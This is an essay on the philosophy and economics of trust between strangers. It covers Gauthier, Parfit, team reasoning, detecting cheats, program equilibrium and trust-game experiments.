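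If A can tell which kind of person B is, a straightforward maximiser ends the standard exchange with 10 and a constrained maximiser with 15. This difference does not depend on B's reputation or on any later dealings. Gauthier imagines a person who knows she will face only one such situation in her life, and argues that she would still do better as a cooperator. He therefore claims to have the internal solution he wanted. Faulkner objects that if A can recognise a constrained maximiser, she knows something about B's motives, and the problem was supposed to rule out such knowledge.

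An egoist might prefer only to pretend to be trustworthy. Gauthier admits that this pretence sometimes benefits the egoist, but he denies that it must always do so. Other people may be too good at spotting it, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great.

Even if pretence fails, Gauthier has so far shown only that B should want to be a constrained maximiser. B still has to choose between 15 and 30 once A has sent the money. Gauthier also claims that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He calls choosing to become a cooperator "the egoist's last act as an egoist". On this view, B then no longer asks what would pay him best, and he is right not to.

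Gauthier's argument develops Hobbes's reply to the Foole. Hobbes denied that anyone could reasonably expect to gain by breaking a covenant. Gauthier accepts that people sometimes will gain, but denies that this makes the breach reasonable. He also concedes more to the egoist than other moralists do. Plato said that the egoist mistakes his true good, and Kant that he mistakes what reason is, whereas Gauthier lets him pursue whatever he values and argues that he will get more of it by restraining himself.

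### Threats and coconuts

Parfit accepted that the hitchhiker should become trustworthy but denied that this makes it rational to pay. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) supports this with an example about threats. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb. He makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. She frees herself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since he then has no reason to threaten her. But in a momentary lapse, he tells her to hand over a coconut or he will kill them both, and if she acts on her disposition to ignore threats, they will both die.

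Her disposition was worth acquiring because it was her only way out of slavery, but it seems absurd to say that it is rational for her to die for a coconut. If it is not, then a disposition that is rational to acquire can lead to irrational acts, and the hitchhiker's payment may be one of them.

Gauthier at first accepted that she would be rational to refuse. He later revised his view, and Parfit examines three versions of it.

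| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Parfit's difficulty |
|---|---|
| you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better | She is rational to refuse the coconut, although she knows that refusing will kill her |
| you have reason to believe that acquiring it did make your life go better | She is still rational to refuse if the disposition once saved her life, even if rescuers have just landed and would soon free her |
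| you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better | B is no longer rational to return the money once he has it |

Gauthier adopted the second version to answer the first difficulty. Parfit suggests the third version to avoid the second difficulty, and it succeeds, since the woman's disposition is now about to kill her. But the third version no longer supports keeping faith. Being trustworthy helps B while he is persuading A to send the money. Once he has the money and can keep it secretly, he would do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to break his promise.

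In Parfit's other example, a robber threatens a man at home. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can no longer frighten him into opening the safe. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier called such acts rational, partly because they help to convince the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber watched the man take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, the act is still rational because it comes from a useful state of mind.

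Gauthier also argued that people who believe his theory do better than people who believe the ordinary theory of self-interest, so self-interest favours switching to his. Shelly Kagan found a gap in this argument. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the ordinary theory is false, it does not matter which beliefs it favours. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the reward would not make the beliefs true.

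I think Parfit is right that a useful disposition does not make every act that comes from it rational. But the woman with the coconut differs from the hitchhiker in a way that may matter. She dies if she acts on her disposition, while the hitchhiker who pays is alive and at home, much better off than if the driver had left him. Similarly, B has 15 after he returns the money, and would have had 10 if A had never sent it.

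### Carrying out the plan

Edward McClennen used this difference in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He thought that a rational agent can adopt a plan and then carry it out because it was the best one available. Suppose that A can tell, before the exchange, what B intends. B ends with 15 if he plans to pay, but with only 10 if he plans to cheat, because A then keeps her money. A cautious B predicts that he would keep the money once he had it, so he rules out planning to pay and ends with 10. McClennen's "resolute" B plans to pay and then pays.

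The cautious B could also get A's money by making it impossible for himself to cheat. If a notary offered, for a fee of 2, to hold the 30 and pay A her share, he would accept and end with 13. The resolute B ends with 15 because he doesn't need the notary. McClennen thought it odd to call the cautious B more rational, when he does worse by his own standards and has to pay to stop himself from cheating.

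Backward induction assumes that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead, so B should ignore how he came to have the 30. McClennen rejects this assumption. B has learned nothing since he made his plan, and he foresaw the temptation he now feels, so it gives him no new reason to change his mind. Gauthier proposed a similar test in the 1990s, under which it is rational to keep to a plan as long as doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker who pays passes this test, and so does B, but the woman who refuses the coconut fails it.

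Parfit had an objection to this too, which he made when discussing a government that threatens to retaliate if attacked. Gauthier had argued that if the threat is a rational policy, carrying it out must be rational as well. Parfit replied that only the intention to retaliate protects the country, and that the retaliation is an unwelcome side effect. Likewise, B's intention to pay got him the money, and paying now gains him nothing. To answer this, McClennen has to show that a past plan is itself a reason to act. Hume denied this when he said that a resolution alone never obliges anyone. Kant thought people could bind themselves by a rule of their own, but only by one that everybody could act on, whereas McClennen's B follows his plan because it serves his ends.

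McClennen's and Gauthier's arguments have the same limit in dealings between strangers, because both require A's decision to depend on B's real character or intentions. If A trusts everybody, or cannot tell an honest man from a good actor, B can also plan to keep the money, and this plan pays 30.

### The Enlightenment Trail

Martin Hollis thought the trouble began earlier, when each person asked only what he or she should do. His *Trust within Reason* (1998) opens with Adam and Eve taking a country walk along the Enlightenment Trail. The trail has six places to stop, and they take turns deciding whether to go on.

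| Stopping point | Worth to Adam | Worth to Eve | Who decides whether to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | Adam |
| Second | 0 | 2 | Eve |
| Third | 3 | 1 | Adam |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 | Eve |
| Fifth | 5 | 3 | Adam |
| Sixth | 4 | 5 | Nobody, since the trail ends |

At the fifth stop, Adam can have 5 by stopping or 4 by going on, so he would stop. Eve foresees this at the fourth stop, where she can have 4 by stopping or 3 at the fifth, so she would stop there. Adam would therefore stop at the third, for 3 instead of 2, and Eve at the second, for 2 instead of 1. Adam works this out at the first stop, where he can have 1 by stopping or 0 at the second, so he stops there. Both would have done better if the walk had ended at any stop from the third onwards. Promising to walk to the end does not help them, because Adam will have the same reason to stop at the fifth whatever he has said.

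Hollis blamed what he called philosophical egoism, the view that Adam and Eve are each moved only by their own desires. Wheeler (2008) explains that Hollis distinguished predicting that people will do something, as passengers predict that a pilot will land the plane safely, from trusting them to do what is right. A prediction based on self-interest fails as soon as self-interest favors doing something else, so Hollis held that promises "lose their power to bind" among egoists.

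Economists have developed an alternative called team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" and then each do their part. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, traces the idea to the philosopher David Hodgson and illustrates it with two footballers. One has to pass the ball and the other has to run to meet it, without speaking to each other. They have an 11 per cent chance of scoring if both go right, a 10 per cent chance if both go left, and no chance if they go different ways. Their coach tells them both to go right. One player objects that going right is a good idea only if his teammate does the same, and that the coach has given his teammate no better reason to do so than he has given him.

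The objection is absurd, but it is hard to fault if each player must start by guessing what the other will do. The coach is speaking to both players, and his advice makes sense as an answer to what they should do together. Both want a goal, and they would face the same difficulty whether they wanted it for a bonus or for the team. The difficulty therefore comes from each player asking what he himself should do, not from their motives.

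Adam and Eve can ask the same question about the trail. The six stops have combined values for the two of them of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, so the last is best for them as a pair. Adam walks past the fifth stop because that is his part of the walk they have chosen, although stopping there would be worth 1 more to him.

### What counts as best for the team?

Comparing combined totals gives the players a reason to keep faith on the trail but not in the standard exchange, where A and B have 30 between them whether or not B returns a share to A. If the team's aim is to have as much money as possible, B is free to keep everything.

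Sugden describes a different kind of team reasoning, in which people look for the arrangement they would all have accepted if they had been able to bargain. A would never have agreed to give B 10 and get nothing back, so this rules out B keeping the 30. Gauthier chooses between fair arrangements by comparing what share of their greatest possible gain each person gets, and he prefers the arrangement in which the smaller share is largest. Measured from the first stop, Adam gets all of his possible gain at the fifth stop and Eve gets 60 per cent of hers. At the sixth, he gets 75 per cent and she gets all of hers, so they should again walk to the end.

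Sugden argues that constrained maximisation is itself a form of team reasoning, because a constrained maximiser acts on a strategy for the pair rather than on her best reply. Gauthier moved further in this direction in later work. Hurley, reviewing Gauthier's *Rational Deliberation* (2022), explains that Gauthier stopped describing rational choice as maximising within limits. He came to think that people who can benefit each other choose rationally when they reach an outcome where nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013) adds that they should cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome instead of looking for their best replies to one another. The agreement is needed because efficiency alone does not rule out cheating. When B keeps all 30, nobody can improve A's position without making B's worse. Only the honoured exchange leaves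 both better off than if they had stayed at home with 10 each.

### Why join the team?

Eve may be willing to think as a member of a pair and still doubt that Adam is. At the fourth stop she can take 4 for certain. If she goes on, she gets 5 if Adam walks past the fifth stop and 3 if he does not, so going on serves her own interests only if he is more likely than not to walk past it. Adam needs the same confidence in Eve at the third stop if he means to walk to the end. Sugden's team reasoners do their part only if they have assurance that the others will do theirs. Without that condition, A would send her money even to a cheat if she reasoned as a team member. Michael Bacharach, another pioneer of the approach, also allowed for the chance that some members of a team would not reason as members.

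B does not have this excuse, because A has already done her part and he has nothing to fear from her. He needs a reason to think of the two of them as a team at all. Bacharach thought that whether people see a situation in terms of "I" or "we" depends largely on psychology. On that view, a B who sees only his own 15 or 30 has not made a mistake in reasoning. Team reasoning describes how honest people think, but it does not show that B must think like them.

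In "Trust in the light of reason", the last chapter of his 1998 book, Hollis contrasts two kinds of reciprocity. In the first, people return favours to those who did them a favour. In the second, if one person helps another, a third person owes something to a fourth, as people might think when they give blood for strangers. Hollis connected this with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who held that people undergo "a remarkable change" when they become citizens. A citizen in Rousseau's sense already thinks as one of a "we", so he does not need a reason to join.

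The change has to include strangers. Members of a team can keep faith with each other while cheating everyone else, much as Sidgwick's tradesmen excused each other's frauds on customers. Hollis hoped that members of a local community could also be citizens of the world, but it is not clear why someone who identifies with his village must also identify with a passing traveller.

Team reasoning owes most to Sidgwick. Hodgson was writing about utilitarianism, and the footballers were meant to show that two people who both want the greatest good may still fail to achieve it if each considers only the effects of his own act. Sidgwick could not rank a person's own point of view against that of the universe. Team reasoning adds the point of view of a pair, a firm or a country, and its defenders have to show why reason should favour one of these when that goes against B's own interest. Hollis's appeal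 to a shared rule also somewhat resembles Kant's view, although Kant thought the rule bound B as a rational being, not as a member of a group.

### Valuing trustworthiness for itself

Bernard Williams doubted that an argument about people's interests could make anyone honest. Faulkner sets out his reasoning from *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Williams imagines a hunter who has just made a kill and would like to keep the meat for his family. Telling the truth about it would benefit everyone else but not him. Each person would like others to be sincere while he remains free to mislead them when it suits him. If people value sincerity only for what it brings them, they have no reason to be sincere in cases like the hunter's, and others will know this. Williams concluded that no society can get by unless its members think trustworthy acts are good simply because they are trustworthy.

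He also thought that no argument from game theory could show that trustworthiness has this kind of value. At most, such an argument could show that B does well to behave as if he valued trustworthiness, which a skilful pretender also does.

Williams tried to explain why trustworthiness is good in itself without reducing it to a means to cooperation. He argued that something has intrinsic value if it meets two conditions. First, human beings must need, or very nearly need, to treat it as good in itself to meet their basic purposes. Second, they must be able to do so coherently, so that the value still makes sense to the people who hold it.

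Faulkner thinks the first condition is too strong as Williams applies it, since people could often cooperate because they know that others fear punishment or want more business. He restricts the claim to one-off dealings with people whose motives are unknown, where he says cooperation can last only if people value being trustworthy for its own sake. He also objects that Gauthier's constrained maximiser switches her trustworthiness on and off depending on whom she is dealing with. A person with a general disposition to trust would see a reason to send the money even when something else outweighed it.

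Parfit's objection has little force against Williams. If B cares enough about keeping faith, he returns the 15 because he wants to, not as a regrettable side effect of a useful disposition, and he would not consider himself better off with 30. Gauthier's critics can reply that this changes the problem, because the backward induction relied on B preferring 30. Williams could agree, since he thought that people who care only about the payoffs cannot solve the problem, and that people in fact care about other things.

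Duncan MacIntosh tries to reach the same conclusion from self-interest. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, he argues that a rational agent who faces such a dilemma must come to care more about keeping the promise than about what he would gain by breaking it. Keeping it then best satisfies his preferences, so he does not have to act against them. But it is hard to make this change last. Suppose B came to care about promises only because people who care about them get sent money. Once he has the money, that reason is gone, and he would have as good a reason to stop caring as he had to start. Hieronymi made a similar point about beliefs that people adopt for the benefits of holding them.

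Gauthier's later essays avoid some of this difficulty. On Hurley's account, Gauthier compares keeping promises with friendship. People get the benefits of friendship only if they act for the friend's sake, and not just when it serves their own interests. Gauthier thought the benefits of a moral life likewise go only to people who treat a promise as a reason in its own right. This may be true of a whole life among people who know one another well. It is less convincing about a single exchange with a stranger, since B can spend A's 15 whatever his motives were.

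Williams's answer is closest to Hume's, since he too starts from the need for cooperation and ends with people who care about honesty for itself. Gauthier suspected that people who understood Hume's theory would lose part of their reason to keep their promises. Williams's second condition requires that this not happen, so he has to show that people can learn why societies need trustworthiness and still value it. This seems possible, since parents who learn that evolution explains their love for their children rarely love them less. But he must also rely on people already valuing trustworthiness, and he offers nothing to make a knave start to value it.

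Evan Simpson (2013), in *Reasonable Trust*, replies to Hobbes by distinguishing strategic reasoning from reasoning modelled on emotional relationships. He counts both as good reasoning, so a person who refuses to cheat even when he is sure to get away with it may be reasonable without being strategically rational. B can then defend returning the money against the charge that he is a fool. But the knave can also defend keeping it, unless reasonableness takes priority over strategy. Sidgwick looked for that ranking and did not find it.

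## Can the trustworthy be told from cheats?

If A can recognise a knave when she meets one, she doesn't need to settle whether he is irrational. Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier all rely on people being able to do this to some extent. Hobbes's confederates can expel an ally who breaks his covenant only if they know that he broke it, and Hume's knave loses other people's trust only when they find him out. In both cases people have to detect a betrayal after it happens. Gauthier needs more, because he wants honesty to benefit people even in a single dealing that nobody else hears about. A has to see what B is like before she sends the money, when he may never have cheated anyone.

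### How good must recognition be?

Gauthier supposes that people are translucent, meaning that others can see their dispositions imperfectly. As Koons (1994) explains the argument, a constrained maximiser is then more likely to be taken for one.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier works out how good people have to be at telling the trustworthy from cheats. Two people meet once, and each chooses whether to cooperate. A player scores 0 if the other exploits her, 1/3 if neither cooperates, 2/3 if both cooperate and 1 if she exploits the other. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other, and q the chance that a cheat deceives one of them.

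A constrained maximiser can count on 1/3. She gains another 1/3 if she meets someone like herself and they recognise each other, and loses 1/3 if she meets a cheat who takes her in. On average she scores

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A cheat also starts from 1/3, and gains 2/3 whenever he takes in a constrained maximiser. Two cheats never make a deal. He therefore averages

1/3 + 2rq/3.

Taking away the 1/3 from both, multiplying by 3 and dividing by rq shows that constrained maximisers do better when

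p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 11 |
| One in four | 5 |
| Half | 3 |
| Three in four | 2.3 |
| Nine in ten | 2.1 |

Honest people do better than cheats only if the chance that two of them recognise each other is more than twice the chance that a cheat fools one of them. This holds however many honest people there are, because a cheat gains twice as much from fooling an honest person as two honest people each gain from finding one another. If few people are honest, they need to be very good judges of character. If two honest people each have an independent 80 per cent chance of spotting the other's honesty, they recognise each other only 64 per cent of the time. With half the population honest, they then do better than cheats only if cheats fool them less than about 21 per cent of the time.

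Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the calculation applies only to a single person joining a population whose members follow fixed rules. If the others are also choosing what sort of person to be, she cannot take r as given, because it depends on what they all choose.

The condition is different in the standard exchange, where only B can cheat. Suppose A sends her 10 if B looks honest, and let p and q now be the chances that an honest B and a cheat look honest to her. An honest B gains 5 when she sends the money and a cheat gains 20, so honest Bs earn more than cheats only if p/q is more than 4, whatever the share of honest people. If 80 per cent of honest Bs look honest, no more than 20 per cent of cheats can. Even then, the advantage of honesty may not last. With those figures, once more than eight in nine Bs are honest, A gains more by sending money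 to everyone than by sending it only to those who look honest. She then stops checking, and cheats earn more again.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) model people who fear that a change of mind will show. Suppose B means to pay, but thinks that if he decides to cheat, there is a chance t that A will notice and keep her money. Cheating then brings him 30 − 20t on average, and he sticks to his plan only if t is at least 3/4.

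### Cheats who learn to look honest

The argument so far treats p and q as fixed, but cheats gain by raising q. Faulkner makes this objection with an example from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. Monarch butterflies are brightly coloured and taste bad, so blue jays leave them alone. Viceroys are good to eat, but they are protected because they look like Monarchs. If at first only Monarchs were bright, and only constrained maximisers presented themselves as trustworthy, the first bright Viceroys would have survived better than drab ones, and the first cheats who learned to appear honest would have done better than those who didn't. As the mimics multiply, the signal becomes less reliable, and jays and trusters rely on it less. They don't ignore it completely, because mimics would then gain nothing by faking it.

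The comparison is slightly awkward, because the Viceroy hides that it is good to eat whereas the cheat hides that he is bad to deal with, but the difficulty is the same. Sober found that where the process settles depends on the type of dynamics one assumes, so nobody can work out in advance that most people who look honest are honest. That may be true in A's society, but she needs evidence for it. Faulkner concludes that Gauthier has not found the internal solution he wanted.

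Suppose that in the standard exchange 80 in 100 Bs are honest, and the cheats learn to imitate them perfectly. A should still send her money, since 80 per cent is more than the 2/3 she needs. But the cheats end up with 30 and the honest Bs with 15, so if people copy whoever is doing best, the honest share will fall. Once it is below 2/3, A keeps her 10. Honest Bs and cheats then both end with 10, so nothing in the exchange itself encourages people to become honest again.

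### Emotions as signals

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that honesty is harder to imitate than this. A person who feels sympathy or guilt has a motive to be honest even when cheating would be profitable, and the same feeling shows in the face and voice in ways that are difficult to control. The blush that gives away Parfit's hitchhiker is a signal of this kind. On Frank's view, B's emotions cost him 15 once he has the money, but A sent it because A saw signs of those emotions.

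Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, argue that it isn't enough for the signal to be harder for cheats to produce. If a mutation allowed some cheats to produce it as easily as honest people do, the mutation would spread. They think a more plausible result is an arms race between deceivers and sceptics, which could leave a good deal of cooperation and a little exploitation. Frank likewise expected people to scrutinise each other more closely the more they stood to lose from cheats. His theory can therefore hold even if every signal can be faked, as long as cheats fake some signals badly enough for others to often notice. Experiments can test whether such signals exist.

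### Predicting what a partner will do

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The players knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other, and they could make promises but not enforce them. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, in the same proportions as Gauthier's scores. Each player predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

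*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and reanalyses one that Jeannette Brosig published in 2002. The paper measures accuracy with an odds ratio, the odds that a guesser expects cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that she expects it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means that her guesses do not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

| Study | People | Minutes of talk | Group size | Odds ratio |
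|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 60 | 25 | 3 or 4 | 0.9 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 84 | 30 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 158 | 10 to 20 | 2 or 3 | 4.0 |

Combining these studies with the 1993 experiment and a 2012 study by Reed and others gave an odds ratio of 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). At that ratio, if half the partners cooperate and guessers expect half of them to, guessers are right about 60 per cent of the time. The third study had the best result, but it was the least like a private exchange because it was the only one in which players learned each other's decisions. Without it, the combined odds ratio is 1.99.

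So people can tell cooperators from defectors to some extent, but not well enough for Gauthier. When guessers do better than chance, p/q is always smaller than the odds ratio. For example, if someone expects cooperation from 80 per cent of cooperators and 67 per cent of defectors, the odds are 4 to 1 and about 2 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 2, but p/q is only 1.2. If the true odds ratio is 1.99, p/q must be less than 2, and on Gauthier's scores cheats do better whatever the share of honest people. Given the confidence interval, the true odds ratio could be high enough to satisfy him, but people would have to be lucky in both their accuracy and the share of honest people around them.

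These figures exclude players who openly said they would defect, whose partners always believed them. They also describe people who had little information about each other beyond one conversation. A few of Brosig's pairs already knew each other and predicted each other perfectly, but in the first of the new studies acquaintances did no better than chance.

What people say about the game may matter more than how they look. In the experiment by Manson and colleagues, 105 students talked in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Two-thirds of their choices were cooperative, but they could not predict which. People who later watched the conversations on video did little better, and the guessers did not agree with one another. The researchers also counted how often each student crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their face or hands. An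 earlier study had linked these gestures to untrustworthiness, but here they did not predict the students' choices.

Schniter and Shields (2024), however, in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed students just before they played, and raters around the world who saw only short clips or photographs predicted the students' choices better than chance. Raters also predicted second-round choices better than chance after seeing how the students had played the first round. First-round play is much harder for a cheat to fake than a first impression, since he has to give up money to do it.

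### Can A tell whether B is lying?

If B promises to return 15, A can at least try to judge whether he means it. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time. They believed 61 per cent of the true statements and 53 per cent of the lies.

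If A judges as well as these people, p/q is about 1.15, and her impression of B should hardly affect her decision. If she thought beforehand that half of such Bs would pay, then after believing one of them she should put the chance that he will pay at just under 54 per cent. She needs that chance to be 2/3, so her impression should change her decision only if she was already between about 63 and 71 per cent sure of him. Below that range she should not trust him even if he seems sincere, and above it she should trust him even if he doesn't.

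Experience does not seem to help. Aamodt and Custer's *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006) combined 108 studies with 16,537 subjects and found that police officers, detectives and judges were no better at detecting lies than other people. Confidence did not predict accuracy, so A should not give her impression extra weight just because it feels strong. A few people score much higher than 54 per cent, but *Lie defectives* in Science News reports that the best of them, at about 75 per cent, did no better than the luckiest guesser would have.

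Lies are hard to detect mainly because there are few good signs of them. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs, and most have no connection with lying, while the rest are generally weak. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Hartwig and Bond, finds that this shortage of good signs is a bigger problem than people looking for the wrong ones.

Frank could reply that experimenters often tell their subjects to lie. Someone who lies on instructions has little reason to feel guilty, so the judge may have no guilt to see. This is a fair point, and it may partly explain why people do better in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, where cheats choose to cheat and keep the money. The odds ratio there is about 2, compared with about 1.4 for lie detection. But even an odds ratio of 2 gives A only weak evidence, and she will usually learn more from B's record than from his face.

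### Players who can read each other's programs

If nobody could hide anything, p would be 1 and q would be 0, and Gauthier's condition would hold however few honest people there were. Computer programs can be transparent in this way, but human beings are not.

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) built programs with different principles and entered them in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. His "moral" programs did better than the amoral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains how two of them worked. The first, modelled on Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperated if the other program would cooperate in return. The second, which Danielson called a reciprocal cooperator, cooperated only if the other program would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

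| Opponent | Constrained maximiser scores | Reciprocal cooperator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Constrained maximiser | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This weakens the hope that being moral will be in people's interest if others can see their dispositions. The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximiser, and does better when it can exploit people who cooperate unconditionally. It resembles Pigden's knave, who behaves well towards people who can retaliate.

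Such programs also face a logical problem. If two players each copy the other's move, they may both cooperate or both defect, and nothing settles which. If one player copies the other's move while the other does the opposite of the first's, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. Programs that try to work out each other's choices can therefore loop forever. Danielson wrote approximate versions that could cooperate with copies of themselves but could not handle every opponent.

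Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a way round this by having the programs compare texts instead of predicting choices. Each player hands in a program, and a computer runs them both. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. This is possible because a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read, as John von Neumann pointed out in the 1940s. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace Tennenholtz's idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

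If both players hand in a program that cooperates only when the other program's text matches its own, both programs cooperate and each player scores 2/3. If one player hands in a different program, the texts differ, so the other program defects and the player who switched scores at most 1/3. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they play only once.

The same method works in the standard exchange, where B's program need not refer to A's. His program returns 15 whenever he receives money, and hers sends 10 if his will return 15. If he submits a program that keeps the 30, hers keeps the 10. This works because B cannot replace his program once the money has arrived. A human B might sincerely intend to return the 15 when A looks into his mind and later decide to keep it, so A needs to know both what he intends and that his intention will last.

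Visibility does not guarantee a fair deal either. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player to. In the standard exchange, A can keep her 10. B could therefore submit a program that returns only 11, and A would still do better to send her 10 than to keep it.

### Why the copying program is fragile

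The program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If two people write it independently and one adds a space or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and the programs defect, although both writers wanted to cooperate and their programs follow the same rule. The writers would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Even then, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to submit a program that always defects can do no better than defect too.

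*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to what its opponent does, not to how its opponent's code is written. With a small probability, say 2 per cent, it simply cooperates. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. If the opponent does the same, each simulation can start another, but each has a 2 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about fifty steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so two programs of this kind always cooperate, even if their code differs. An opponent that always defects can exploit the program only 2 per cent of the time, and would score about 0.35 on average instead of the 2/3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

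Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study such programs more generally in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. These programs respond only to behaviour, so they treat two opponents that act the same in the same way. This makes them more robust than Tennenholtz's, but the simulation has to predict accurately how the opponent will behave in the real game. An opponent that could tell when it was being simulated could cooperate then and defect when the payoffs were real, much as a sensible knave behaves well whenever he thinks someone is watching.

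## What experiments show about trust between strangers

A can seldom tell from B's face or voice whether he will cheat, but experiments can help her estimate the chance by showing how often people in his position do. Since the 1990s, economists and psychologists have had thousands of strangers take part in versions of the standard exchange, often under conditions close to a private, one-off deal. The results also test what Hobbes, Hume and Kant assumed about people like B.

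### Do strangers share when they have nothing to gain?

In 1995, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the trust experiment that most later ones copy. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, they put students at the University of Minnesota into 32 pairs and gave each student 10 dollars. One student in each pair, the truster, could pass any part of her money to an anonymous trustee. The experimenters tripled it, and the trustee returned as much or as little as he liked. Each pair played once, and not even the experimenters could tell who had done what, so trustees had no reputation to protect and no penalty to fear.

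Thirty of the 32 trusters sent something, although backward induction predicts that nobody will. The average amount sent was 5.16 dollars. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average the trusters lost 50 cents.

The experimenters then showed 28 new pairs a summary of these results before they played. This time only 6 of the 24 trustees who had received more than a token amount returned a dollar or less, and the trusters made an average profit of 1.10 dollars. This happened even though the summary showed that many people had kept the money, which might have taught the trustees that doing so was normal. With so few pairs, the improvement could be partly luck.

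*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Trusters sent half their money on average, and trustees returned 37 per cent of what they could have returned, which *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the analysis, defines as a share of the multiplied sum. When the experimenter triples the money, a truster needs a third of it back to break even, so 37 per cent leaves her slightly ahead. Results varied widely, with trusters sending 31 per cent of their money in one experiment and 76 per cent in another. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al. 2006) reports that the loss trusters made in 1995 has recurred in many later experiments.

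Most participants in these experiments were students. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues 2024) reports an online experiment with 7,236 people, in samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States. Each participant first chose how much of 10 units to send, and then said how much they would return as trustee for every amount they might receive. They sent 6 units on average, and only 5 per cent sent nothing. If a truster sent 5, the trustee held 25, counting his own 10, and returned about 9.25 on average, or 37 per cent. The most common choices were to return 5 and to return 10, and returning 10 leaves both players with 15.

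This 37 per cent is a share of everything the trustee held, whereas Johnson and Mislin's similar figure is a share of the tripled sum alone. Measured their way, the 37 per cent comes to about 62 per cent, so these trustees were far more generous than the usual laboratory trustee. One reason may be that they committed themselves for eleven possible sums before any money had arrived. Another may be that participants knew the researchers would pay them for only one of several games, chosen at random.

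Another meta-analysis, *Sex Differences in Trust and Trustworthiness*, covers 77 papers and 17,082 participants. Men sent somewhat more than women, but the sexes did not differ reliably in how much they returned. Kovacs and her colleagues likewise found that women sent about 0.6 units less out of 10. They also found that personal characteristics of this kind were poor predictors of how much a person would send.

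### Trust or generosity?

A truster who sends 5 dollars may expect a profit, or she may be pleased that a stranger will have 15. In a 2004 paper, James Cox tried to separate these motives with three games. The first was the ordinary trust game. In the second, the trustee could not send anything back, so whatever a truster sent was a gift. In the third, the trustees automatically received the amounts that trusters had sent in the ordinary game, so no truster had chosen to depend on them. Cox's trusters sent about 6 dollars in the ordinary game and about 3.60 when nothing could come back. His trustees returned about 4.90 when a truster had chosen to send the money and about 2.10 when they had received it automatically. He concluded that part of what looks like trust is generosity, and that trustees respond to being trusted.

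Only the finding about trusters has held up well. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the three games online with American participants. Trusters again sent less when they could get nothing back, but trustees who received their money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partners had chosen to send it. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, had found the same pattern among workers on an online marketplace.

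These replications bear on Pettit's claim that being trusted gives people a new motive to prove reliable. In the example of the clerk who sends money by mistake, A's confidence was supposed to lead 25 more Bs in every hundred to pay up. Among anonymous strangers online, the effect seems too small to detect. Pettit could correctly reply that a trustee has little esteem to win from a partner he will never meet, but much the same is true of a private one-off exchange.

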